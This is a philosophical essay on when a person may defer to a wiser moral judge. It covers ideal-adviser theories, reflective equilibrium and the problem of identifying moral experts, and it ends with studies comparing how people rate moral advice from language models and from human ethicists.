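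Some economists object that there is no perfectly rational person inside each of us whose consistent preferences we could discover. Fumagalli replies that his theory does not need one. He points to Bernheim and Rangel's method, which starts from people's choices. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on how the options are described, the method leaves open which is better for her, unless she has made a demonstrable mistake about what they are. For example, if she would pay £20 for a concert ticket under one description and £30 under another, an economist could give a range for what the ticket is worth to her, but not an exact figure.

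Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people willingly revised some of their inconsistent choices. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea may well change one of these preferences when somebody points out the circle. If so, people want for themselves at least some of the consistency that philosophers expect of an adviser.

Even a well-informed preference may still fail to make its object good. Hausman and McPherson, whom Fumagalli quotes, treat preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. If people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do so, their preferences will be reliable evidence, whichever theory of well-being is true. Fumagalli objects that we often cannot tell whether the evidence is reliable without relying on a particular theory. That is a problem for Hausman and McPherson, but it does not show that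 informed preferences constitute anyone's good. His arguments seem stronger as a defence of using informed preferences to evaluate policies, since economists have to rely on something and informed preferences are usually a better guide than uninformed ones.

This standard is easier to apply than Railton's but leaves more mistakes uncorrected. We can find out whether Lonnie would still want milk if he knew about dehydration by telling him about it. But a woman with accurate information about a job may form a considered preference for it and still loathe it within a year, as her fully informed self would have known she would.

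### The friend as a reporter

If an ideal adviser theory is true, the daughter's friend can at best report what the father's own adviser would want for him, and the report may be wrong. The friend's own ideas about how to die well matter only as a source of guesses about the father's. The friend needs to know about the father and about what each choice would bring, and in that respect the friend's task is much like the biographer's.

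This makes deferring to the friend less troubling in one way. What the father would want for himself under given conditions is a question about his psychology. If the daughter accepts the friend's answer, she mostly relies on the friend for non-moral facts, which Howell considers unproblematic. But she also has good evidence of her own, because she has known her father all her life.

To report correctly, the friend must know what the two choices would be like. If the daughter tells her father, he might grieve until he dies, or grieve for a few days and then write a letter he is glad to have written. If she says nothing, he might stay hopeful, or gradually guess the truth and have nobody to talk to about it.

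The friend must then work out which of these futures the father would want for himself if he could see them all clearly. A sympathetic person can easily slip into asking what she would want in his place. If the friend recommends silence for every dying parent, whatever they are like, she may be making this mistake. Suppose that years ago the father's own mother was dying, the family hid it from her, and he never forgave them. His adviser would take that into account, and so should the friend. But he may have been angry on his mother's behalf, and he keeps changing the subject when his son comes up. The friend has to guess what that means, though his adviser would know.

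With most choices, the daughter could check the friend's report by informing her father and seeing what he preferred, as a doctor can with Lonnie. She cannot do that here, because giving her father enough information to have an informed preference about hearing the news would mean telling him the news. She could instead ask him, in general terms, whether he would want to know if something had gone wrong in the family. His answer would not be decisive, because he would not know what had happened, and the question might make him suspicious. But his answer would still be some of the best evidence that she or the friend could get.

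Finally, idealised versions of the same person may disagree, so there may be no single answer. Two idealised versions of the father might differ only in the order in which they took in the facts. The first learned of his son's refusal before he imagined the weeks of waiting, and he sees those weeks as a humiliation. The second imagined the waiting first, and he thinks of it as the last time he was happy. They would agree about some things, such as that the daughter should not let him find out from a stranger, but the first would want her to tell him and the second would not. If neither is a better idealisation than the other, the friend who says "do not tell him" is choosing between them, and knowing the father better would not show that the choice was right.

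The daughter also has an ideal adviser, who might want her to tell her father, because otherwise she will have to live with the secret for another forty years. If her father's adviser would want her to keep quiet, the two advisers would not contradict each other, since one is concerned with her good and the other with his. The friend could report both advisers' views correctly without telling her what she ought to do.

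## Reflective equilibrium and one's own starting points

The daughter can hardly decide what she ought to do without relying on what she already believes. She thinks, for example, that doctors should not lie to their patients and that old quarrels matter less near the end of a life. Rawls called a method of working from such convictions "reflective equilibrium". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The method seems to leave little room for deference. If a moral belief has to fit a person's other convictions, even a wise judge's verdict may be of no use to her when it does not fit them.

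### How the method works

Reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are able to judge well and want to get the answer right. Rawls excludes judgments they make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A considered judgment can be about one case or about morality in general.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, give the example of Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should tax people to provide a good life for everyone, and that the American economic system is unjust. She sets the last belief aside because she suspects it comes from envying the very rich or from not understanding the economy.

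Oona then looks for a principle that would explain the beliefs she has left. One candidate is that society should maximise total well-being. This explains the taxes but not the rewards, since redistribution might increase well-being regardless of who had worked hard. A second candidate is that everyone should have fair access to social advantages and be able to keep what they deserve under rules that do the most for the worst off. This explains the rewards, but it guarantees people only a good start, so some could still end up poor through their own choices.

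Oona prefers the second principle, so she has to adjust something. She asks herself why hard-working people should pay for others to spend their lives surfing, and decides that taxes should provide education and healthcare instead of a good life for everyone. She could have changed the principle and kept the judgment. Rawls calls even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". Oona reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree and she knows how they support each other.

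Oona would have reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium if she had only looked for a principle that fit her initial judgments, with minor corrections. To reach a *wide* one, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, economics and the nature of persons. For example, Oona believes that nobody is responsible for what they do, because everything has prior causes. If so, it is difficult to see how anyone could deserve a reward for hard work. She is surer of her ethics than of her metaphysics, so she still thinks hard work should be rewarded. But she also comes across the argument that people can be entitled to things they do not deserve, and she now says that hard work *entitles* people to a reward. In a narrow search, she would not have considered either her belief about responsibility or the argument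 about entitlement.

Philosophers disagree about how far reflective equilibrium may take someone from her initial views. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, follows Michael DePaul in allowing radical changes of mind, which need not come from philosophical argument. A white middle-class man might revise his views after watching a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, and Knight thinks this could properly correct for the limits of his earlier experience. Knight also rejects Rawls's suggestion that people may discard judgments in which they have little confidence. Suppose one principle fits all ten of someone's hesitant judgments about ten cases, and a rival fits only a single judgment, which she holds with complete confidence. If she discards the hesitant judgments at the start, she will choose the rival without considering the ten judgments that support the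 first principle.

### The coherence objection

The method suggests an argument against deferring to a wiser judge:

- What justifies a moral belief is its coherence with the believer's own considered judgments.
- A wiser judge's verdict may not cohere with the believer's considered judgments.
- When it does not, the believer is not justified in adopting it, however insightful the judge.

If this argument is sound, premise (3) fails exactly when deferring would make the most difference, because if a verdict already fits the daughter's outlook, she might have reached it by herself.

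The argument works only if a belief must cohere with one's other beliefs to be justified, which Kauppinen and Hirvelä doubt. Someone could know, and so be justified in believing, that it is wrong to bomb civilians who threaten nobody, even if she accepts a misguided moral theory that permits it. A defender of the coherence requirement might reply that her belief fits many of her others, such as that it is wrong to kill a harmless stranger. But then a belief can be justified even if it conflicts with some of a person's other beliefs, and the daughter could say the same of her friend's verdict.

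Coherence does not seem to be sufficient either. An employer may prefer one candidate out of prejudice, sincerely believe he is unprejudiced, and have beliefs that fit together perfectly. Brandt argued that the starting points need some credibility that does not come from coherence. Many defenders of reflective equilibrium now agree, and say that coherence strengthens whatever justification considered judgments already have. On this view, it is not obvious why the daughter's judgments should have this independent credibility and her friend's should not. One answer is that whatever seems true to a person is to some extent justified for her, and the friend's verdict does not seem true to the daughter. But it may well seem true to her that the friend is a good judge.

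Coherence is more plausibly necessary for moral understanding than for justified belief. The woman whose theory permits the bombing cannot explain why it is wrong or say what would have to change for it to be permissible. Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that reflective equilibrium may be the best feasible way to gain such understanding, whatever its merits as a test of justified belief. So if the daughter adopts a verdict that does not fit her outlook, she will probably not understand why it is right. This is a drawback, but she could still be justified in believing the verdict.

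When a wiser judge's verdict fails to cohere with the daughter's considered judgments, it may conflict only with her judgments about telling people the truth, or with everything she believes. It may also conflict with what she believes now, or with what she would believe after sensible revision. A man who gradually realises that he has been unfair to his wife for twenty years accepts something that conflicts with much of what he used to think. If a conflict with present beliefs were enough to rule out a new one, he could never be justified in changing his mind.

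The phrase "however insightful the judge" is partly right. If the daughter had no reason to think her friend insightful, the friend's insight would not justify her in adopting the verdict, just as an accurate thermometer that looked broken would not justify her in believing its reading. But she has a reason, because she has several times come to think her friend was right.

### A verdict as testimony

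Beliefs about who judges well belong in a wide equilibrium, along with beliefs about psychology and economics. The daughter believes that her father is proud, that he tires easily, and that when she and her friend disagree about how to treat someone, the friend is usually right. Given that last belief, the friend's verdict is evidence, and if the daughter rejects it, she may have to give up one of her beliefs.

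Rawls gave other people's views a smaller role. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that only the views of the author and the reader count for his purposes, and that others' opinions serve "only to clear our own heads". Knight thinks that we can have faith in our own judgments only after looking at other people's, but that the individual must make the final decision. The individual may still defer, since she may decide to trust someone else. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that under the method, no one may exclude a class of considered judgments, or treat one as justified, in advance. If we extend this to other people's judgments, the daughter can neither ignore the friend's verdict because it is someone else's nor assume that it must prevail.

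Her trust also needs independent support. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of the method, required that background theories not rest on the same judgments that support the principle, because those judgments would then count twice. If the daughter trusted her friend only because they had always agreed about honesty, the friend's agreement would add little to her case for honesty. Her trust comes instead from disagreements that she later settled in the friend's favour. This is better support, although she still used her own judgment to settle them.

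Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguish two ways of using a verdict like the friend's. The daughter could adopt it as a new belief, or she could take it as a sign that she has misjudged the evidence she already had. They imagine a diner who calculates her share of a bill as £17.88 and then learns that the other nine people at the table all got £17.99. It would be strange if she remained just as confident. In moral cases too, someone can become less sure, or suspend judgment, without forming a new moral belief. So even if the coherence objection showed that the daughter must not adopt her friend's verdict, she might still be wrong to stay as confident as before.

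Suppose that she holds four considered judgments:

- A surgeon who told a patient that her operation had succeeded, when it had failed, wronged her.
- A manager who knew that an employee was about to lose his job, and let him take out a mortgage, wronged him.
- Her husband would wrong her if he hid the fact that he had lost their savings.
- She would wrong her father if she did not tell him about his son.

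She also accepts the principle that people are entitled to important news about their own lives, even when it will hurt them. The principle implies all four judgments, so she is in a narrow equilibrium. Her friend, who has heard all this, tells her that she would not wrong her father by keeping quiet, but does not explain why.

The daughter could keep her principle and all four judgments without contradiction, because someone who is usually right is sometimes wrong. But she needs some reason to think the friend is wrong this time. Perhaps the friend does not know that the father never forgave his own family for hiding his mother's illness from him. Or perhaps the friend has been right mostly about children and knows little about old men.

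She could instead become less sure that silence would wrong her father. This would be sensible if the friend has all the same facts and the daughter suspects that she wants to speak because she hates keeping secrets. Because the principle implies this fourth judgment, she cannot consistently be more confident of the principle than of the judgment. If she is only 60 per cent sure that silence would wrong her father, she can be at most 60 per cent sure that the principle holds without exception. She can remain as sure as ever of her judgments about the surgeon, the manager and her husband.

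She could instead give up the fourth judgment and look for a narrower principle. She might first try the principle that people are entitled to news they can still act on. The patient could have had another operation, the employee could have kept renting, and she herself could start saving again. But her father could still write to his son, so this principle does not support her friend's verdict. She might then try the principle that people are entitled to important news unless they would rather not know it. The patient, the employee and she herself would all want to know. Her father changes the subject whenever his son comes up, so perhaps he would not. This principle explains the first three judgments as well as the old one did, and it also explains why she would not tell a cousin a genetic test result he had asked not to hear. If this principle convinces her, she is no longer deferring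 to her friend, though her friend's verdict led her to it.

If she finds no such principle, she could still accept the verdict and conclude that people are *nearly always* entitled to painful news. She would then really be deferring. Her friend's long record of good verdicts about similar cases favours this, as does her own failure to find anything the friend has missed. But her view would become less systematic, and she would not know which other cases are exceptions.

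She could also give up all four judgments and decide that nobody is ever entitled to painful news, but one verdict about one father is far too little to support that. The method does not require any of these revisions. But at least one of them lets her adopt the verdict on trust and keep her beliefs coherent, so the coherence objection does not rule out deference in general.

### Bad starting points

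In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to make someone's moral beliefs reasonable. Whether a judgment counts as considered depends on the conditions in which someone makes it, not on its content. So a calm, well-informed and confident man with nothing to gain could have the considered judgment that everyone ought occasionally to kill someone at random. He could compare it with his other judgments, consider rival principles and the arguments for them, make every adjustment the method requires, and still keep the judgment if enough of his other beliefs supported it. He would then have followed the method correctly and still hold an unreasonable belief. Kelly and McGrath conclude that some considered judgments do not deserve to be taken into account.

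They object that this man's belief is acceptable by the method's standards, not merely that different people may end up with different views. Realists should expect some careful people to go wrong, since they do not think any method is sure to find the moral facts.

Yuri Cath replies that a single absurd judgment would not survive, because it would conflict with too many others. To keep it, the man would need many terrible convictions, and probably some terrible background theories. Cath thinks it is then no longer obvious that he is unreasonable rather than just very badly wrong. Kauppinen and Hirvelä make a similar point by comparing two women who both believe in random killing. Anna has tested the belief in every way she can, while Bella has never examined it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think Anna's belief is unjustified but her inquiry was impeccable, because she could have done nothing more.

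These replies may rescue the method as an account of responsible inquiry, but neither they nor more reflection of the same kind would help Anna's victims. Anna needs a better starting point, and other people have one. A neighbour who has never read any philosophy could tell her that she must not kill anyone, and she would do much better to defer to the neighbour than to go on reflecting. So Kelly and McGrath's argument, though it was about the method, also gives some support to deferring to people with better starting points.

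Less extreme distortions can also survive reflection. One study found that the order in which professional philosophers considered cases affected their judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Someone who had seen the cases in a different order might notice the mistake, though she could make a similar one herself.

The idea that some people have better starting points is old. Aristotle thought that a student of ethics needs a good upbringing, and he had little hope of arguing people into caring about justice if they did not already share roughly the right convictions. He also recommended starting from reputable opinions, including those of people known to be wise. Anna would have trouble following this advice, because if she judges wisdom by her own convictions, she will count as wisest the people who agree with her about killing.

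Rawls tried to avoid this circle in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), an early version of his method. He starts from the considered judgments of "competent moral judges", whom he identifies by their traits and not by their verdicts or principles. They have normal intelligence, know the facts of the case, keep an open mind, and try to allow for their own biases. They also have sympathetic knowledge of other people's interests: they can imagine what those interests mean to the people who have them, and they consider each as carefully as if it were their own. He contrasts this approach with ideologies that reserve moral knowledge for one race or class, although belonging to it has no known connection with gaining knowledge.

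This test allows starting points that are not one's own. If the daughter is too upset to judge and her friend is not, Rawls would begin with the friend's judgment. He assumed that people of normal intelligence, as well as brilliant people, have moral insight, so a great many people could qualify.

The test would probably exclude Anna, since it is hard to see how she could treat her victims' interests as her own and still recommend killing them. If she somehow passed, another of Rawls's conditions would exclude her judgment about killing. A judgment counts only if competent judges at other times and places have generally reached it in similar cases. That protects the method against one competent person with an absurd conviction, but it would not help if most competent people shared the conviction. (The traits themselves also need some defence, as Anna may not see why a good judge should be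 sympathetic.)

### Wiser for everyone, or only for some

Rawls accepted that even one person might reach more than one equilibrium, depending on how her reflection went. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses a small example to show how this could happen. Someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, and that a bystander may divert the runaway trolley but must not push the man off the bridge. She then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. The principle fits her judgments about the judge and the bridge, but not her judgment about diverting the trolley. She could give up that judgment or look for another principle.

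Freivogel's computer model chooses between such revisions by scoring them. A revision scores well if the theory fits the judgments, if it is simple and implies a lot, and if the judgments stay close to those the person started with. With these three criteria weighted at 55, 35 and 10 per cent, the model keeps the principle and drops the judgment about diverting the trolley. Someone who cared more about staying close to her original judgments might keep the judgment and drop the principle.

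Freivogel then ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two different starting points for each. The process increased agreement but did not always lead to a single result. Using a different model, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* that a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria, even when every member reaches an equilibrium. Freivogel's simulated people never consult each other, and their random sentences are not about anything, so the results concern the structure of the method. Real people share upbringings and argue with one another, which could make them agree more, or less if they argue in separate groups.

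Suppose the daughter and her friend have each reached a wide equilibrium and still disagree. The friend thinks that in someone's last weeks, peace of mind matters more than the truth, and the daughter thinks the opposite. Whether the friend could still be the wiser one depends on what makes such judgments true.

If realism is correct, the daughter and the friend can't both be right about what she should do. A person's equilibrium is at best evidence of the moral facts, and the friend's may be better evidence because the friend started closer to those facts. In that case the friend is wiser, even for people whose own reflection would never lead them to agree. But the daughter may be unable to tell this from her own equilibrium.

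Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, describes a further difficulty for realists. In one community, the word people use to decide what to do applies to killing one person to save five. In another, the corresponding word refers to a different property and applies to letting the five die. Both communities could know everything about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill the one. A sage from the first community could therefore accurately tell visitors from the second which acts have the property her people call "right", and the visitors could believe her and still not know why they should do those acts. She might insist that only her people's word refers to what everyone should really do, but a sage from the second community could say the same of her own people's word.

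A constructivist could hold that a moral claim is true for a person if it belongs to the coherent set of beliefs she would reach from her own starting points. Sharon Street defends a view of this kind. Because coherence makes moral beliefs true on this view, it answers the complaint that coherent beliefs may still be false. But it also seems to imply that someone really ought to kill people if her convictions favor killing and are coherent enough. Most philosophers find this hard to believe, since the wrongness of torture or murder does not seem to depend on anyone's beliefs about it.

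On this view, the friend could be a wiser judge for the daughter only by knowing better than she does where her convictions lead. That would make the friend a kind of interpreter, like the statesman's biographer. The friend's equilibrium would matter only as a clue to the daughter's, and a good one only if they had started from similar places. The same friend might have nothing to teach someone with completely different starting points.

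Other constructivists follow Kant and think that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to some moral conclusions, whatever their starting point. If they are right, one person could be a wiser judge for everyone by being better at working out these commitments. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Kant's view, nobody has privileged access to moral truth, and everyone has equal standing in reasoning about what to do. A wiser person could be the first to find an argument for one of these conclusions, but others could in principle follow it.

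Before deciding that neither is wiser, the daughter and her friend could look for where their views diverged. Scanlon recommends asking whether two people started from different judgments, revised them differently, or considered different principles, and whether either now thinks the other chose better. The daughter might find that she had never seriously considered that peace of mind could outweigh the truth. If they find no mistake on either side, Scanlon would say that both views may be equally justified. The friend would then have no claim to be the better judge of that question, though the two might still agree that the daughter must not lie to her father if he asks her directly.

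The friend's record is informative because the daughter came to agree each time through her own reflection. This suggests that they had similar starting points on those questions, or at least that her own convictions led her to the same conclusions. A constructivist like Street could take the record as good evidence that the friend sees where the daughter's values lead, and a realist could take it as evidence that the friend was right if the daughter's judgment had improved in the meantime. But the record is weaker evidence about how much the truth is worth to a dying man if the two have never shared a starting point on that question.

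## How a wiser judge could be recognised

The daughter's friend may be a better judge than the daughter, but this helps the daughter only if she can tell that the friend is better. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce observe in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* that people have at various times taken gurus, elders, priests, shamans and philosophers for moral experts. These can hardly all have been good choices. These supposed experts are also supposed to be good at different things.

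### Theory, cases and conduct

A professor of ethics who can explain every objection to Kant is an expert in moral theory. A ward sister who notices that a family is bullying a patient into another operation, and knows what to do about it, is an expert in judging cases. A bus driver who has looked after his disabled brother for thirty years, patiently and without resentment, is an expert in living well, even though he has never wondered why he should do it.

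Bina and colleagues say a moral expert can be either an "epistemic authority", who knows or understands more about moral questions than most people, or a "skilled agent", who consistently acts better than most people. Some philosophers require a moral expert to be both, but Bina and colleagues find this too strict, because the two do different things for a community and a person can be good at one without the other.

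Premise (2) is about who is more often right, so the daughter needs someone like the ward sister. The professor's learning and the bus driver's kindness matter to her only if they are signs of good judgment about cases like hers, and they may not be. The bus driver might have no idea what to tell her, since he has never had to choose between honesty and mercy. Good conduct is also hard to identify without relying on current ideas of it, which may be mistaken. For example, a Victorian looking for a model wife might have picked a woman who never contradicted her husband.

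### Moral philosophers as experts

Hospitals already consult ethicists much as they consult kidney specialists. In *Moral Expertise*, Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018) describe a man of 45 who refuses to have a gangrenous leg amputated, although the operation would probably prolong his life. His wife says he is not in his right mind and wants to live. His son says his father would rather die than be disabled. The surgeon cannot reach her superior, so she calls an ethicist.

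Many well-known philosophers have been sceptical of moral expertise. C. D. Broad thought that moral philosophers had no special information about right and wrong, and Gilbert Ryle thought that morality contained nothing to be an expert about. Bernard Williams said that there were no experts in ethics and singled out medical ethics as an implausible attempt to produce some. Philosophers today seem more willing to believe in moral expertise. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 of them, from almost a hundred countries, in which a large majority did. Almost 40 per cent said that philosophers were better than other people at analysing moral questions, and almost 50 per cent said that they were also better at knowing what to do on particular occasions. The respondents had a stake in these answers, since they were judging their own profession.

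The best-known argument that moral philosophers are better moral judges comes from Peter Singer. A moral philosopher understands moral concepts and the main ethical theories, reasons carefully, and has time to gather the facts and think about them. Singer infers that she will reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who has little time and does not know the arguments. It would also be odd if philosophers understood moral problems better than other people but judged them no better. Someone who understands what makes lying wrong, and why some lies are worse than others, should have at least a slight advantage in deciding whether a particular lie is wrong.

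Sarah McGrath rejected Singer's criteria in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. She said that any undergraduate who had paid attention in an introductory course would meet them, and so would two professors who disagree about everything. If a yes-or-no question splits the profession in half, the average philosopher does no better on it than a coin toss. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how such disagreement limited MedEthEx, a program that learned to give ethical advice from a medical ethicist's verdicts on training cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what one particular ethicist would say.

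Disagreement is less damaging if it mostly concerns hard questions, as it does among doctors. It may also look worse than it is. Gibert points out that philosophers advance their careers by finding new objections, sometimes to views that nearly everyone accepts. This gives them a reason to publish disagreements, but it also means their profession does not directly reward them for being right.

Research has found that the order in which philosophers see cases affects their judgments. Several studies have also looked at how ethicists behave, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has done much of this research. Leah Pierson mentions a finding that ethicists are more likely than other people to believe that one should give to charity, but do not give more.

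McGrath compares these ethicists to doctors who smoke outside their hospital, whose smoking does not make us doubt their knowledge of medicine. This seems right, but we have plenty of other evidence that doctors know about lungs, and it is less clear what similar evidence we could have about ethicists. The charity finding is better evidence about how ethicists live than about how well they judge, since a stingy professor may be right that she ought to give more. If nobody could live by the professor's principles, that would be a reason to doubt them. But as McGrath says, even if Singer lived strictly by his principles, we could still wonder whether they were true.

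Whether philosophers are moral experts may depend on the conditions in which they judge, just as a forecaster's accuracy depends on how far ahead she is predicting. A philosopher may judge better than most people when she has a week to think, knows the facts and has written about similar cases, but no better than the ward sister when a decision is needed at three in the morning. This view fits the mixed evidence well. To find out which conditions matter, though, researchers would need a way to tell when a philosopher had judged correctly.

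### Checking a judge's record

McGrath argues that morality seems to lack an independent check on who judges well. We can check a weather app by going outside and a cobbler's work by wearing the shoes, even if we can't make any ourselves. Someone with no sense of direction can still tell whether a guide got her to the station. Singer is a utilitarian and Christine Korsgaard is a Kantian, so they will sometimes give different answers to moral questions. To decide which of them is the better judge, however, we have to use our own moral judgment.

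Howell presents the problem of recognising a wiser judge, known as the credentials problem, as a dilemma. To establish that a judge has been right in the past, one must already be able to detect the relevant moral truths. So either one cannot establish that the judge is reliable, or one has no need to defer.

McGrath thinks that morality differs from other subjects here only in degree. Wrong policies tend to make things go badly, and unrest is some evidence that a society is unjust (though a harsh enough government may prevent any unrest). If moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might also find it much easier to identify the experts. The daughter has some evidence from outcomes too. If she keeps quiet and her father dies peacefully, she will know that her friend was right about his peace of mind, but not whether her father was entitled to the truth.

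Most of us know some of the right answers about what is good, but the dilemma assumes that people know either all of them or none. Suppose that the daughter is right about 60 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions, and that she scores advisers by how often they agree with her. An adviser who was always right would agree with her 60 per cent of the time, and one who tossed a coin would agree 50 per cent. She could therefore tell them apart without knowing all the answers, although she would need about a hundred cases to be at all confident.

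But an adviser who shared all her mistakes would agree with her 100 per cent of the time, so she would rank him above the one who was never wrong. If she were right only 40 per cent of the time, she would also rank the coin-tosser above the perfect judge.

A better method is to look only at past disagreements. McGrath suggests in *Moral Knowledge* that if you and I have often disagreed, and I have usually come to agree with you after more reflection, experience or discussion, I may reasonably think you are more likely to be right in our current disagreement. The daughter has this kind of evidence about her friend. An adviser who shared all her prejudices would get no credit for it, since they would never have disagreed.

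It matters why the daughter came round to her friend's view. Suppose the friend once urged her to invite a difficult cousin to her wedding, and she refused. If she changed her mind ten years later, after her sister-in-law left her out of a party, that counts in the friend's favour. It counts for much less if she changed her mind because the friend brought it up every Christmas. Members of a cult come round to their leader's views even more often than she does to her friend's. She should also try to remember how often the friend came round to *her* view, which people probably keep track of less.

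Pierson and Gibert asked McGrath whether we could apply this method to history. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath agreed that such a record would count in favour of utilitarianism, but said we would have to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. We would also be judging those records by our present opinions, so we would penalise anyone who is right about something that we are still wrong about.

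### Howell's replies

Howell argues that moral experts need not be especially hard to identify. A person who is a good judge of some values can check an adviser's record on those, and then defer to the adviser about others. For example, the daughter may be confident about what is fair between children, find that her friend is always right about it, and so trust the friend's judgement about the dying.

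A good record on some moral questions is evidence about others only if the same ability is at work in both. Someone who never makes exceptions might, for that reason, have flawless judgment about keeping promises and terrible judgment about mercy. The test cases also have to be hard enough for some advisers to get wrong and easy enough for the daughter to check the answers. Nearly everyone knows it is wrong to torture people for fun, so a perfect record on questions like that would not distinguish the friend from anybody else, or Singer from Korsgaard.

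Howell also points out that we can learn of someone's reliability from other people. We trust scientists because they work at respected institutions or publish in respected journals, and we usually know about those institutions and journals only from testimony too. But that testimony ultimately depends on people who saw the eclipse happen when the astronomers said it would, whereas a moral adviser's reputation may come entirely from people who liked the advice. The daughter could still learn from her friend's other acquaintances. If several of them had also resisted the friend's advice and later changed their minds, and they did not all belong to the same church, she would have more evidence than her own experience could give her.

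Howell says that in the most advanced parts of science, only a few experts can evaluate one another, and the rest of us defer to them anyway. This is true, but even physicists whose work nobody else understands belong to a profession that helped to build our phones, so outsiders can test some of its claims by using the results. Pure mathematics might be a closer comparison, since outsiders cannot test most theorems this way. But mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing about whether a proof works, and moral philosophers have no similar record of agreement.

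Howell's most general reply is that we do not usually have to establish that a source is reliable before we learn from it. If we did, we would first have to check whatever we used to check it, and we could never begin. People ask strangers for directions and believe them unless something seems wrong, and the daughter could believe her friend in the same way. But if two strangers pointed in opposite directions, she would want to know which of them lived nearby. Similarly, if another friend tells her to speak, she would want to know which friend is the better judge.

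Howell considers the objection that moral disagreement removes this default trust. He answers that people hardly disagree about many moral matters, and that deferring about those seems no better than deferring about disputed ones. That is a good answer to his question of why moral deference seems worse than other deference. It is less useful to the daughter, because people do disagree about what to tell the dying.

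### Indirect signs

If the daughter cannot check enough of her friend's verdicts, she can look at how the friend reaches them. Bina and colleagues describe Schaefer and Savulescu's list of six abilities of a reliable moral judge: reasoning logically, understanding moral concepts, knowing the relevant facts, revising her opinions when she should, understanding other people's points of view, and avoiding bias. An observer can look for most of these without knowing the right answer to any moral question.

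Consistency is the easiest sign to defend. If someone gives opposite verdicts on the same case on different days, at least one verdict is wrong, whatever the truth about morality may be. Pierson complains that the boards that review medical research reach different conclusions about what counts as minimal risk. If they are applying the same standard to the same studies, some of them must be mistaken. But a person can also be consistently wrong, like Anna with her belief in random killing. Inconsistency is therefore stronger evidence against a judge than consistency is in her favour.

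Impartiality is often easy to see. McGrath recalls Montaigne's suggestion that people in a quarrel should stop a passing stranger and ask who is right. They can tell that the stranger has nothing to gain, even if they don't know the answer themselves. But the stranger may also know nothing about the quarrel, or have dreadful values.

Admitting mistakes is a more ambiguous sign. If the friend says, "I was wrong about your cousin", this suggests that she reconsiders her verdicts and would tell the daughter if she changed her mind about the father. An adviser who never admits a mistake has probably not looked for any, but one who has to admit a mistake every week is not a good judge. Humility is also easy to fake. The trickster who robbed the widow would have apologised for some small error if he thought it would make her trust him. It is harder to fake consistency for years with someone who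 is paying attention.

We have no agreed list of correct moral judgments against which to test these signs, but they are associated with accuracy in subjects where we can check. Witnesses who stand to gain from a verdict are less reliable, and accountants who ignore their errors make more of them. Unless moral judgment is very different from every other kind, bias and carelessness should make it less accurate too. This argument is weaker for the ability to understand other people's feelings, which matters much more in ethics than in accountancy. The signs are perhaps most useful for ruling out people who are not wiser judges.

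### What people respond to

Psychologists have recently studied how people rate and follow moral advice, mostly by comparing human advisers with language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models tested are now well out of date, but the experiments are still informative about the people who read the advice.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who had written each one. The participants rated evaluations by the model GPT-4 above the human ones on almost every measure. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so the comparison was not very demanding.

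*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. However, GPT-4o may have seen some of these columns in training.

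Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They showed the model one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their pilot study included 100 people recruited online, 69 business students at the Wharton School, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. Participants who rated single pieces of advice found Appiah's and GPT-4's about equally useful. Those who chose between the two without knowing the source preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The figure was 59.6 per cent for the online participants, 55.5 per cent for the academics and clergy, and 51.3 per cent for the students. Of these three, only the online participants' figure differed significantly from an even split.

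None of this shows that the models gave better advice. When people rate advice as "morally correct", they compare it with what they already believe, just as the daughter does when she scores advisers by agreement. If a slaveholding town in 1800 had rated one sermon for slavery and one against it, the sermon for slavery would probably have won on every measure, including thoughtfulness. High ratings are evidence that advice is right only if the raters are good judges, and the ratings cannot show that they are. An expert panel has the same problem, because somebody had to decide who the experts were. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly sees no reason to trust the average opinion of people who read a dilemma quickly over the opinion of Appiah, who had thought about it for a long time.

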